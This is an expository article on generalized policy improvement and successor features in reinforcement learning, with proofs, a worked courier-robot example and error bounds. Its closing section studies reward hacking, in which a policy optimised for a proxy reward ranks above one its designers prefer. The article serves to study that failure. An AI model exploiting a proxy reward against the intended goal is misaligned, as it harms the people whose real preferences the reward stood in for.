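# Generalized policy improvement and rewards it was not trained on: what is guaranteed, what is not, and what testing can show

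## Policies, rewards and successor features

Generalized policy improvement (GPI) is a reinforcement learning method that builds a new policy from several existing ones. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts step by step in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. GPI takes a set of policies, called the policy library, and a reward function, and produces a policy that does at least as well under that reward function as every policy in the library. GPI is attractive mainly because training a policy from scratch takes a great deal of data. Someone who already has one policy that seeks coffee and another that seeks food would like a policy that seeks coffee and avoids food without having to train again.

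The guarantee covers only the reward function used to combine the policies. But people write reward functions, and they leave things out. How the combined policy performs under a different reward, including the one its designers had in mind, is a separate question, and stating it precisely requires a few definitions.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016), which introduced GPI, defines it with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. The dynamics give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The reward function r(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step.

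Rewards that come later count for less. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and the return is the sum

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the second, 0.81 at the third and 0.729 at the fourth.

The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. The action a need not be the one that π would have taken in s. (This looks like a technicality, and GPI depends on it.) Action values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

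Q^π(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, s′) + γ Q^π(s′, π(s′)) ]

Here E stands for the average over the possible next states. The value of an action is the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Policy evaluation means computing Q^π for a given policy. Policy improvement then changes the policy to choose the action with the highest Q^π in each state. Richard Bellman, who founded dynamic programming in the 1950s, proved that the new policy is never worse than the old one. Under certain conditions, repeating the two steps ends in an optimal policy, one that gets the highest expected return from every state. The regret of any other policy is the optimal policy's expected return minus its own.

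Whether a policy is optimal, and how much regret it has, depends on the reward function. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a survey that covers machine learning and neuroscience, describes the two classical ways to handle a change in reward. A model-based system stores the dynamics and the reward separately, so it can recompute everything after a change, but this takes a lot of computation and a good model is hard to learn. A model-free system stores only the action values. This makes decisions fast, but the values combine what will happen with how much it is worth, so a new reward can make all of them wrong at once.

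### From a linear reward to successor features

Successor features pull those two ingredients apart. The starting point is a reward in the form of a weighted sum:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The vector φ holds the features. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates* (Alver and Precup, 2021) describes these as salient events, such as picking up an object of a certain type, and the weights w as preferences towards them. For a delivery robot, the features might be the parcels it delivers and the vases it breaks at each step. Weights of 1 on parcels and 0 on vases give one reward function, and weights of 1 and −5 give another.

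Put this reward into the definition of the action value, writing φ₁, φ₂ and so on for the features at successive steps:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

= E[ φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + … ]

= E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ] · w

= ψ^π(s, a) · w

In the third line, the weights come out of the sum because they are the same at every step, and the expression that remains does not contain the reward. Barreto and colleagues call this expression the successor features of (s, a) under π. Each component of ψ is the expected discounted total of one feature, such as parcels or vases. Given ψ, we can compute the policy's value for any weights by multiplying each component by its weight and adding the results.

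Successor features have a Bellman equation of their own:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ(s, a, s′) + γ ψ^π(s′, π(s′)) ]

This is the equation for action values with the feature vector in place of the reward, so in principle any method that learns action values can also learn ψ. The usual choice is temporal-difference learning, which moves the current estimate of ψ a little towards the features observed in one step plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

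Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, illustrate the arithmetic with a commute. One route to the office has length 4 and passes a café that scores 3 for coffee and 5 for food. When distance matters 1.5 times as much as coffee and food does not matter, the weights are −1.5, 1 and 0, and the route is worth −6 + 3 + 0 = −3. When the commuter is hungry, the weight on food rises to 1 and the route is worth −6 + 3 + 5 = 2, which can be calculated without travelling it again. Re-scoring a policy under many rewards from one set of successor features is called generalized policy evaluation.

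The linear form restricts which rewards can be expressed only when the features stay fixed and the rewards vary. Any single reward function fits the form, because one can take the reward itself as the only feature and give it a weight of 1, as Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) note in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. With fixed features, multiplying the successor features by the weights gives exact values only for rewards in the span of the features, meaning rewards that some choice of weights reproduces. For example, if the features cover only parcels and vases, no choice of weights yields a penalty for scratching the floor. For a reward outside the span, one can fit the nearest weighted sum by least squares, but the resulting values are only as good as the fit.

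The idea of successor features predates the term. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that a learner which estimates future returns should treat two states as similar to the extent that similar states follow them, and showed on a navigation task that temporal-difference learning can produce a representation with this property. His successor representation records, for each state s, the expected discounted number of future visits to every state under a given policy. The value of s is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward of the state it refers to. (Papers differ on whether the present state counts as the first visit, but the choice does not matter here.) If each feature marks one state, so that φ has a 1 for the current state and 0 everywhere else, successor features are the same as Dayan's representation.

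A list with one entry per state becomes unmanageable when there are very many states. Carvalho and colleagues present successor features as a way round this, replacing the states with a few features that many states share. Successor features keep two limits of the original list. They belong to one policy, so a different policy needs its own. They also belong to one environment, because ψ depends on the dynamics. ψ is still good if the reward attached to each feature changes, but it may not be if a wall moves.

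### A courier with two policies

In a small numerical example, a courier robot can be in four states, A, B, C and D, with two actions in each. The discount factor is 0.9, and the features are parcels delivered and vases broken, in that order.

In A the robot can exit with 1 parcel (action x) or go on to B (y). In B it can exit with nothing (p) or go on to C (q). In C it can exit with 2 parcels (u) or go on to D (v). In D it can exit with nothing (e), or with 3 parcels and 1 broken vase (z). Exiting ends the run. Each action has only one possible outcome, so the formulas don't need expectations.

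Policy 1 takes action x in state A, p in B, v in C and z in D. Policy 2 takes a different action in every state: y in A, q in B, u in C and e in D.

Starting in A, policy 1 exits at once with one parcel, so its successor features are (1, 0). Policy 2 moves to B, then to C, and exits there with two parcels at the third step. Each parcel is discounted to 0.9² = 0.81, so the policy's successor features from A are (1.62, 0). The second component is zero for both policies because neither breaks a vase when it starts in A. If w₁ is the weight on parcels, the value from A is w₁ for policy 1 and 1.62w₁ for policy 2. Changing the weight on vases would therefore make no difference in a test that ran the two policies only from A.

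The recursion fills in the other entries, from the last state backwards. Under policy 1, for example, going from C to D leads to action z, so the entry for that move is 0.9 × (3, 1) = (2.7, 0.9). The entry for going from B to C is then 0.9 × (2.7, 0.9) = (2.43, 0.81).

| State | Action | Outcome | ψ under policy 1 | ψ under policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | exit, 1 parcel | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
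| A | y | go to B | (0, 0) | (1.62, 0) |
| B | p | exit, nothing | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | q | go to C | (2.43, 0.81) | (1.8, 0) |
| C | u | exit, 2 parcels | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| C | v | go to D | (2.7, 0.9) | (0, 0) |
| D | e | exit, nothing | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| D | z | exit, 3 parcels, 1 vase | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

The 0.9 in the row for C and v represents one whole vase, one step away. Policy 1 would break that vase if it reached C, but it never does so from A, so its rule for C is never used on that path.

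### The improvement step

Bellman's improvement step works with the action values of one policy. GPI does the same with several. Given policies π₁ to πₙ and their action values for one and the same reward, the GPI policy takes in each state s the action

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

where Qᵢ is the action value of πᵢ, and argmax picks out the action for which the quantity is largest. For each action, find the library policy that would make the most of it afterwards, and note that value. Then take the action with the highest noted value. After the step, do the whole comparison again in the new state.

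Suppose the courier's improvement reward, the reward function used in this comparison, is 1 per parcel and 0 per vase. In A, action x is worth 1 whichever policy follows. Action y is worth 0 if policy 1 follows and 1.62 if policy 2 does. GPI uses the higher value for y, 1.62, and so takes y over x. The robot doesn't have to follow policy 2 after that, because in B GPI compares the actions again using B's values.

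In the commute example, when distance has weight −1.5 and coffee and food each have weight 1, the best path goes to café A, then café B, then the office. None of the three routes in Barreto and colleagues' library follows this path, but GPI finds it by switching between policies. From home, the route that visits only café A has the highest value, so the robot goes to café A first. There, the highest value comes from continuing a different route, which reaches café A through a park and then goes on to café B. If the park route were removed from the library, GPI would never go from café A to café B, because no remaining policy does.

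GPI can even take an action that no policy in the library would take in that state, as Alver and Precup point out. This is where the technicality about Q^π comes in: the comparison runs over all actions, including those that every library policy passes over. (It cannot happen to the courier, whose two policies between them already cover both actions in every state.)

Barreto and colleagues introduced GPI for sets of tasks that share their dynamics and differ only in reward. One of their examples is an animal that values water and food more or less depending on how thirsty or hungry it is. Another is a producer whose production line is stable while prices change. In both, the dynamics stay fixed and only w changes. They also explain why GPI on its own would be inefficient in this setting. It needs the action values of every old policy under the new reward, and the computation used to evaluate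 n possibly mediocre policies could have gone into n rounds of ordinary policy improvement. Successor features remove this objection, because the new action values are just ψᵢ(s, a) · w with the new w. However, *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) points out that the improvement theorem doesn't require successor features and holds for any correct action values.

### Two ways to change the reward

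Once GPI has produced a policy, asking how it performs under another reward can mean two things. They are easy to confuse because both involve the same library and the same new reward.

The scoring reward, with weights w′, is the reward used to evaluate the finished policy, and the improvement reward has weights w. In the first case, the policy stays fixed. GPI chose its actions by comparing the values ψᵢ(s, a) · w, and only the reward used to evaluate it has changed. The finished policy has its own successor features, and its value under the scoring reward is the dot product of those features with w′. Finding these features requires a new evaluation of the finished policy. Taking the highest entry in the library doesn't give them, because the maximum over the library's action values is in general not the value of any actual policy.

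In the second case, the improvement step runs again with the new weights. GPI now compares ψᵢ(s, a) · w′, so it may prefer different actions and produce a different policy, which is then scored with the same w′. The same reward is therefore used for improvement and scoring again. The later papers *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* (2022) and *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) build this case into their notation by defining the GPI policy as a function of both the state and the weights, so the behaviour automatically changes with the weights. The measure of success in Barreto and colleagues also belongs to this case, because they assess the policy that the system follows after the new weights become available. So does zero-shot reinforcement learning, the field that Di Ventura and colleagues survey, which aims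 to produce a policy for a new reward without further training.

Suppose an engineer runs GPI on the courier's library with a weight of 1 on parcels and 0 on vases, then ships the robot to a customer who cares about vases. In the first case, the robot keeps its policy and the customer judges it. In the second, the engineer puts a negative weight on vases and runs the improvement step again. The second case needs w′ as an input, so the engineer cannot run it for a preference that nobody has written down. The first needs nothing from the engineer, because the customer's preferences apply to the robot's behaviour whether or not anyone turns them into weights.

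## What the improvement theorem guarantees

Whether the weights stay fixed or change, the policy comes out of the same improvement step, and the main result about that step is an inequality that Barreto and colleagues proved when they introduced the method. It allows for library values that are slightly wrong, as learned values nearly always are. Write Q̃ᵢ for the estimate of Qᵢ, and suppose that no estimate is off by more than ε, for any library policy, any state and any action. GPI chooses its actions from these estimates. Then, for every state s and action a,

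Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

where Q^π is the true action value of the GPI policy. If the values are exact, ε is 0 and the penalty disappears. The GPI policy is then at least as good as the best library policy in every state, even if different library policies are best in different states. With only one policy in the library, this is Bellman's old improvement theorem.

### The proof with exact values

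Suppose first that ε = 0. Let M(s, a) = maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a), the value that GPI computes for each action. This is the value of taking action a and then permanently following whichever library policy has the highest expected return from there. The GPI policy never commits to one library policy, because it compares them again in every state. The proof shows that delaying the commitment by one step never lowers the value.

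Suppose the robot has taken action a and landed in s′. For every library policy πᵢ,

M(s′, π(s′)) ≥ M(s′, πᵢ(s′)) ≥ Qᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′))

The first inequality holds because GPI takes the action with the highest M, which is at least as high as the M of the action πᵢ would choose. The second holds because M is a maximum over the policies in the library.

The next ingredient is the Bellman operator of the GPI policy, T. It takes any table F with one number per state and action and turns it into a new table:

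(TF)(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, s′) + γ F(s′, π(s′)) ]

Applied to M, it gives the value of taking a, letting GPI choose one more action, and only then handing over. With the inequality above,

(TM)(s, a) = E[ r + γ M(s′, π(s′)) ] ≥ E[ r + γ Qᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′)) ] = Qᵢ(s, a)

The final equality is the Bellman equation of πᵢ. The line holds for every policy in the library, so TM is at least M everywhere.

Raising the entries of a table can't lower any entry of what T returns, so TM ≥ M implies T(TM) ≥ TM, and repeating the step gives M ≤ TM ≤ T²M ≤ … After k applications, the table gives the value of letting GPI choose k actions before the handover. T also multiplies the largest difference between any two tables by at most γ, so the sequence converges to the only table that T leaves unchanged, which is Q^π. Since the sequence starts at M and never decreases, Q^π ≥ M.

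The equality with Qᵢ(s, a) is where the proof needs a single reward. The r inside T is the reward that scores the finished policy, and the r in the Bellman equation of πᵢ is the reward under which someone evaluated the library. If the two differ, the expression on the right is no longer Qᵢ(s, a) and the argument stops. (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, derive a bound for that case, with an extra term for the largest gap between the two rewards.)

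The proof works for any library policies, including bad ones, wherever they came from, as long as their values under the new reward are correct. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, states the theorem for new weights that are a linear combination of the weights on which the library policies were trained, but the proof does not require this condition.

The same equality does depend on the dynamics, because both averages over s′ must use the same probabilities. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, study a case where they don't, in which each member of a team, such as the traffic signals of a city, runs GPI on its own library. A member's stored values are correct only if its teammates follow their old policies, but the teammates are recombining their libraries too, so the values are out of date as soon as everyone starts. For any team of two or more,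 Zhao and Li construct tasks in which the resulting joint behaviour is strictly worse than every policy in the library, even though each member's reward depends only on its own action. One central GPI step over the same library reaches the optimum in those tasks.

### The proof with errors

With estimates that are off by up to ε, GPI maximises M̃(s, a) = maxᵢ Q̃ᵢ(s, a), which is itself within ε of M. Repeating the one-step argument with M̃ gives

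TM̃ ≥ M − γε ≥ M̃ − (1 + γ)ε

The γε appears because the estimates in s′ may be wrong by ε and count one step later. The other ε is the price of going back from M to M̃. Each further application of T can lose γ times as much as the one before, so the total loss is at most

(1 + γ)ε · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ)

and Q^π ≥ M̃ − (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ). Replacing M̃ by M costs ε one last time, and the two amounts add up to 2ε/(1 − γ).

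If one action's estimate is ε too high and another's is ε too low, the robot can choose the first action even though it is worse by as much as 2ε. The robot might make a mistake of that size at every step, and the discounted sum 2ε + γ2ε + γ²2ε + … is the penalty.

### The courier with weights (1, 0)

The courier robot's improvement reward is again 1 per parcel and 0 per vase, so the action values are the first components of the successor features. GPI compares the following numbers.

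| State | Highest value of each action | GPI takes |
|---|---|---|
| A | x: 1 (either policy); y: 1.62 (policy 2) | y |
| B | p: 0 (either policy); q: 2.43 (policy 1) | q |
| C | u: 2 (either policy); v: 2.7 (policy 1) | v |
| D | e: 0 (either policy); z: 3 (either policy) | z |

From A, the robot goes through B and C to D and exits there with three parcels at the fourth step. Its return is 0.9³ × 3 = 2.187, against 1 for policy 1 and 1.62 for policy 2. No policy can do better from A under these weights. The route also breaks a vase, which has zero weight in the return. The value GPI computed for y in A was only 1.62, so the true return is well above the theorem's lower bound.

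The gain comes from combining parts of both policies. Improving policy 1 on its own leaves x as the choice in A, because going to B is worth nothing if policy 1 then exits with nothing. Improving policy 2 on its own takes the robot to C, where it takes two parcels rather than going on to D, because policy 2 would exit from D with nothing. Ordinary improvement therefore leaves the returns from A at 1 and 1.62. It does correct policy 1 in B and policy 2 in D, and a second round would use those corrections to find the route worth 2.187. That round would first need a new evaluation, whereas GPI finds the route in one step from values it already has.

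Barreto and colleagues give a condition for this kind of gain. If no single library policy is best in every state, the GPI policy is strictly better than each of them in at least one state. The courier example meets this condition because policy 2 has the higher value in A (1.62 against 1) and policy 1 has the higher value in C (2.7 against 2). If one policy is best in every state, GPI reduces to ordinary improvement of that policy. The same happens if the new policy is added to the library and the step is repeated with the same reward, because the new policy is then best in every state and the old ones are no longer needed.

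### A floor relative to the library

The theorem compares the GPI policy only with the policies in its library. If the courier's library held only policy 1, GPI would keep x in A and earn 1, less than half of the 2.187 available, and the theorem would still hold. A bound on the shortfall from the optimum is a stronger guarantee, as *Robust Successor Features* (2026) points out, but it also requires knowing how close the new task is to tasks that the library policies solve.

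The inequality is also about expected return. A policy that earns 10 in half of its runs and 0 in the other half ranks above one that earns 4 every time, and GPI will choose the first if both are available. A GPI policy can therefore satisfy the theorem and still fail completely in many runs, even when some library policy never fails. The library policy may be the better choice for someone who needs a minimum return from each run.

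The condition on ε is hard to meet because it has to hold for every entry. The courier's table has sixteen, one for each action under each policy. Suppose fifteen are exact, but the estimate for exiting from B with nothing under policy 1 is 2.5 when it should be 0. GPI goes to B as before, compares 2.5 for exiting with 2.43 for going on, exits, and earns 0. This is worse than both library policies, although the average error over the table is only about 0.16. The theorem still holds, but with ε = 2.5 it guarantees only a return from A of at least 1.62 − 50 = −48.38, which is uninformative because no run in this environment can earn less than 0.

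In a large problem nobody can check every entry, and the largest errors are likely to be in states that the agent rarely visited during training. Low average error on the training data therefore doesn't establish the ε that the theorem requires.

### How large the penalty gets

At γ = 0.9, an error of ε = 0.05 can cause a loss of up to 2 × 0.05/0.1 = 1. At γ = 0.99, the same error can cause a loss of up to 10. Part of this increase reflects the larger returns. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second, so the maximum loss is a tenth of the range in both. However, estimates of larger quantities usually have larger errors. If the estimates are accurate to half a percent of the highest return, ε rises from 0.05 to 0.5 when γ goes from 0.9 to 0.99, and the maximum loss becomes 100, the entire range.

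These are worst cases, and the actual loss can be zero. The closest decision on the courier's route is in A, where y leads x by 0.62. As long as every estimate is within 0.31 of the true value, no error can reverse that lead or the larger ones in the other states, and the robot still earns 2.187. With ε = 0.05, the theorem guarantees only 1.62 − 1 = 0.62. The loss from an error depends on how close the decisions are, which the bound doesn't take into account.

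The number of library policies doesn't appear in the penalty either, and Barreto and colleagues note that the penalty is the same as for improving a single policy. A larger library can still increase the penalty, because each extra policy adds more estimates and ε has to cover the largest error among them.

### Why the maximum favours overestimates

The faulty entry in B caused harm because it was too high. An error of 2.5 in the other direction would have changed nothing, because the maximum for exiting would have been policy 2's correct value of 0, and q would have been chosen by a wide margin. An underestimate doesn't affect a maximum when a higher value is available, but an overestimate can raise it wherever it occurs.

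This bias is well known from Q-learning, an algorithm that learns action values by taking a maximum over its own estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) calculates its size in a simple case, where m actions have the same true value and the estimates have independent errors uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Each estimate's error averages zero, but the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.6 for four actions. GPI takes its maximum over policies as well as actions, so ten policies and four actions give 40 estimates. Under the same assumptions, the highest of these is too high by 39/41, or about 0.95, on average.

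Van Hasselt and colleagues also prove that overestimation can occur without independent errors. If the estimates for m equally good actions are right on average but have a mean squared error of C, the highest one exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). They add that any harm comes from uneven errors, because raising all values equally leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. On several Atari games, a deep Q-learning system predicted far higher returns than its policy earned, and in the worst cases its scores fell when the overestimation began.

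GPI is less exposed to overestimation than Q-learning in one respect. Q-learning uses the maximum in its own training targets, so an overestimate in one state spreads to the states before it. Evaluating a fixed library policy involves no maximum, so the bias enters only when GPI chooses an action. Choosing actions is GPI's purpose, however, and Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that an overestimated value may determine the choice. In their experiments, they kept updating the successor features of whichever policy supplied the highest value, so acting on an overestimate also produced the data to correct it. This works only if the system keeps learning while it is in use.

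Double Q-learning reduces overestimation by using one set of estimates to select an action and another to evaluate it. The second set is not especially likely to overestimate the selected action's value. Van Hasselt and colleagues extended the method to deep networks, but *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes that version as only a partial fix. For GPI, *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2022) instead computes upper and lower bounds on the optimal values for the new task and uses them to constrain the estimates. Those bounds are also sensitive to errors in the values for the training tasks.

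### Planning a few steps ahead

Another way to rely less on the library's values is to look further ahead before using them. In *Multi-Step Generalized Policy Improvement by Leveraging Approximate Models* (2023), Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues add a model of the environment, with estimated dynamics and rewards. Their method, h-GPI, uses the model to search for the best plan over the next h steps. It scores each plan by adding up the predicted rewards and uses the library's highest value only for the state where the plan ends. It then takes the first action of the best plan and replans from the next state. With h = 0 this is ordinary GPI, and as h grows it approaches full planning.

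The courier whose library holds only policy 1 benefits from looking ahead. Under plain GPI, it exits from A with one parcel. With an exact model and h = 1, it looks one step ahead to B, where going on to C is worth 2.43 under policy 1. Going to B is therefore worth 0.9 × 2.43 = 2.187, so the courier sets off on the best route without policy 2.

The theorem changes in two places. The floor is no longer the best library value but the value of planning perfectly for h steps and then following the best library policy, which is at least as high. The penalty becomes

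2/(1 − γ) · [ γ^h ε + (1 − γ^h) K ], with K = (ε_r + γ ε_p v)/(1 − γ)

Here ε_r is the model's largest error in the reward of any state and action, ε_p is its largest error in the next-state probabilities (the sum of absolute differences over next states), and v is the size of the highest optimal value. The bracket is a weighted average of the error in the library's values, ε, and the accumulated error of the model, K. Planning further ahead shifts weight from ε to K, so it lowers the penalty only if K is smaller than ε.

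With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 again, five steps of planning with an exact model reduce the penalty from 1 to 0.59. But say the model misplaces half a percentage point of probability, so that ε_p = 0.01, and v is 3, as it is for the courier. Then K is 0.27 and the penalty after five steps is about 2.8. A small error in the model can add more to the penalty than the value errors that the model was meant to replace, although the higher floor may make up for it.

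In practice, h-GPI did better than one would expect from such numbers. Alegre and colleagues tested it in a grid of four rooms where a robot collects three types of object and moves in a random direction 10% of the time. They added random noise to every entry of the learned successor features. Plain GPI failed badly at all three noise levels, while h-GPI came close to its noise-free performance once h was large enough. This test favors h-GPI because the noise is drawn separately for each entry, and taking a maximum tends to select values that such noise has inflated. The errors of a trained network are usually less independent. On a simulated robot arm that pushes a block, where the system had to learn a model of much more complicated dynamics, returns dipped slightly at intermediate values of h, which Alegre and colleagues suspect was due to errors in the model. The average return was still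 above that of plain GPI for every h they tried, but h-GPI needed more computation before each action.

The same reward function r applies to the planned steps, the library values at the end of the plan and the return in the conclusion. With a good model, more planning brings the courier closer to the best policy for the specified weights. For weights of 1 and 0, that policy goes through D and breaks the vase.

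## The same policy scored by a different reward

An engineer who ships that policy may find that the customer minds about the vase. Suppose the customer would give up ten parcels to save one vase, so that the scoring reward has weights (1, −10). Nothing about the robot changes. Starting in A, it still takes three parcels and breaks one vase at the fourth step. Its successor features are 0.9³ × (3, 1) = (2.187, 0.729), and its return under the customer's weights is

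2.187 × 1 + 0.729 × (−10) = −5.103

Neither library policy breaks a vase from A, so policy 1 still earns 1 and policy 2 earns 1.62. GPI combines two acceptable policies into one that is worse than both. The improvement theorem still holds, because its ranking of the three policies applies only under the weights (1, 0). Rerunning the improvement step with the customer's weights would avoid the loss.

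If a broken vase counts as a loss of c parcels, the GPI policy's return is 2.187 − 0.729c. This falls below policy 2's return once c exceeds 0.567/0.729, or about 0.78, and below policy 1's once c exceeds 1.187/0.729, or about 1.63. Even a customer who would give up only one parcel to save a vase is therefore better off with policy 2. Beyond these points, the loss grows linearly with c, without limit.

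An engineer who watched both library policies start from A would never have seen a vase break, because it takes policy 2's moves to reach C and policy 1's to go on from there. The library's successor features did include the vase, since the entry for going from C to D under policy 1 is (2.7, 0.9), but the comparison multiplied the 0.9 by zero. (A scratched floor would have had no entry at all.)

### Which rewards preserve the improvement

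The two thresholds are instances of a general condition. Let ψ^π be the successor features of the GPI policy from the start state, with its own choice as the first action, and let ψᵢ be those of library policy i. Under scoring weights w′, both returns are dot products with w′, so the GPI policy is at least as good as policy i exactly when

(ψ^π − ψᵢ) · w′ ≥ 0

The bracket is the change in behaviour, measured in discounted parcels and vases. For the courier the two conditions are

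1.187 w′₁ + 0.729 w′₂ ≥ 0 (against policy 1)

0.567 w′₁ + 0.729 w′₂ ≥ 0 (against policy 2)

Each condition divides the plane of possible weights in half along a line through the origin. The weights that satisfy both conditions form a cone: multiplying a set of weights in it by a positive number, or adding two sets together, gives weights that are also in it. So if a policy keeps its improvement for two customers, it also keeps it for anyone whose preferences are a weighted average of theirs. The improvement theorem guarantees that the improvement weights lie inside this cone or on its edge.

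One edge of the courier's cone runs in the direction (1, −0.78), where the penalty for broken vases exactly cancels the gain over policy 2. The other runs in the direction (−1, 1.63), which penalizes parcels and rewards broken vases. The angle between them is about 159 degrees, or 44% of the full circle. Reversing the signs of the weights reverses every comparison, so in another 44% of directions the GPI policy is no better than the worse library policy. In the remaining 11% or so, it lies between the two. Hardly any customer wants broken vases, so consider only directions with a positive weight on parcels and a zero or negative weight on vases. The cone covers 42% of these, and the GPI policy is worse than both library policies in 35%.

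The distance from the improvement weights w to the line for policy i is the gain over that policy under w, divided by the length of the change in behaviour, ψ^π − ψᵢ. The courier's gain over policy 2 is 0.567 and the change in behaviour has length 0.92, so the new policy still does better than policy 2 under any weights within 0.61 of (1, 0). An improvement therefore holds under larger changes to the reward weights when the gain is large relative to the change in behaviour. If the gain is zero but the behaviour differs, w lies on the line, and an arbitrarily small change in the weights can make the new policy worse than policy i.

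The cone also depends on the starting state. If each broken vase subtracts the reward of 2 parcels, the GPI policy does worse than both library policies from A. But a robot that starts in D gets 3 − 2 = 1 by taking the parcels and breaking the vase, while policy 2 exits with nothing. The theorem's guarantee holds in every state under the improvement reward, but under another reward it can hold in some states and fail in others.

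### A bound from the largest difference per step

Checking the cone requires an evaluation of the finished policy and a candidate for w′. A much cruder guarantee needs neither. Suppose that the improvement reward r and the scoring reward r′ never differ by more than δ at any step. Over a whole run, the returns of any one policy under the two rewards then differ by at most

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ)

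Write J(π) for the return of the GPI policy under r and J′(π) for its return under r′, and the same for library policy πᵢ. Then

J′(π) ≥ J(π) − δ/(1 − γ) ≥ J(πᵢ) − δ/(1 − γ) ≥ J′(πᵢ) − 2δ/(1 − γ)

The middle step applies the improvement theorem with exact values. The outer steps switch between the two rewards, one for the GPI policy and the other for the library policy. So the GPI policy's value is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below that of any policy in its library.

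For the courier, the two rewards differ by 10 at the step that breaks the vase and agree everywhere else. With δ = 10 and γ = 0.9, the bound allows a loss of up to 200. The actual loss to policy 2 is 6.723.

Most of the gap comes from assuming that the rewards differ by 10 at every step forever. The courier breaks only one vase, at the fourth step, where discounting reduces the difference of 10 to 7.29. Knowing that no run lasts longer than four steps would by itself reduce the bound from 200 to about 69. The bound also allows for the library policy to gain as much from the new reward as the GPI policy loses, but the library policies never touch the vase and gain nothing. Finally, the bound leaves out the GPI policy's lead of 0.567 under the old weights, which reduces its shortfall from 7.29 to 6.723.

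Without such knowledge, the bound cannot be improved. If two endless corridors have equal reward under r, GPI may pick either one. If r′ is lower than r by δ at every step in the chosen corridor and higher by δ in the other, a library policy that takes the other corridor does better under r′ by the full 2δ/(1 − γ).

One could also treat the wrong reward as an error in the library's values and apply the theorem's error penalty. The values would be off by up to δ/(1 − γ) = 100, and the penalty would be 2 × 100/0.1 = 2,000. Comparing whole policies, as above, gives a bound ten times tighter because it counts the disagreement once per policy rather than again at every decision.

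δ is a poor measure of whether two rewards agree. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an overview of open problems in learning rewards from people, points out that two reward functions can rank all policies identically and still be arbitrarily far apart, or rank them in opposite orders and be arbitrarily close. For example, raising the courier's weight on parcels from 1 to 100 changes the reward for taking three parcels by 297 without changing how any policies rank. Lowering the weight from 0.001 to −0.001 reverses every ranking, though the same reward changes by only 0.006. The bound still holds in the second case, since all the returns are tiny, but it doesn't show which policy is better.

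### Hackable pairs of rewards

Since rankings matter more than distances, a natural question is which pairs of rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied it for the situation in which a designer optimises a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

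J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If there is no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable pair may still disagree about ties, so that one reward treats two policies as equal and the other prefers one of them. The courier's weights (1, 0) and (1, −10) are hackable, with policy 2 and the GPI policy as the two policies.

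Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a cleaning robot and three rooms. The owner values each room at 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. This pair is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because cleaning the kitchen can at most make up for one skipped room, which leaves the owner's values tied. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner prefers the opposite. A proxy that rewards all rooms equally is unhackable if the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if they are 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

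Even the safe pairs in this example are safe only if the robot cannot act at random. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, a robot that cleans just the kitchen gets 0 from the proxy and 1 from the owner. A robot that cleans just the attic, and does so half of the time, gets 0.5 from both. The second robot therefore scores higher under the proxy, although the owner prefers the first.

This is a general fact about stochastic policies, which choose actions with given probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two rewards are unhackable on the set of all such policies, then either they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. A proxy that simplifies the true reward in any way that affects the ranking is hackable. (They consider environments with finitely many states and actions, and policies that depend only on the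 current state.)

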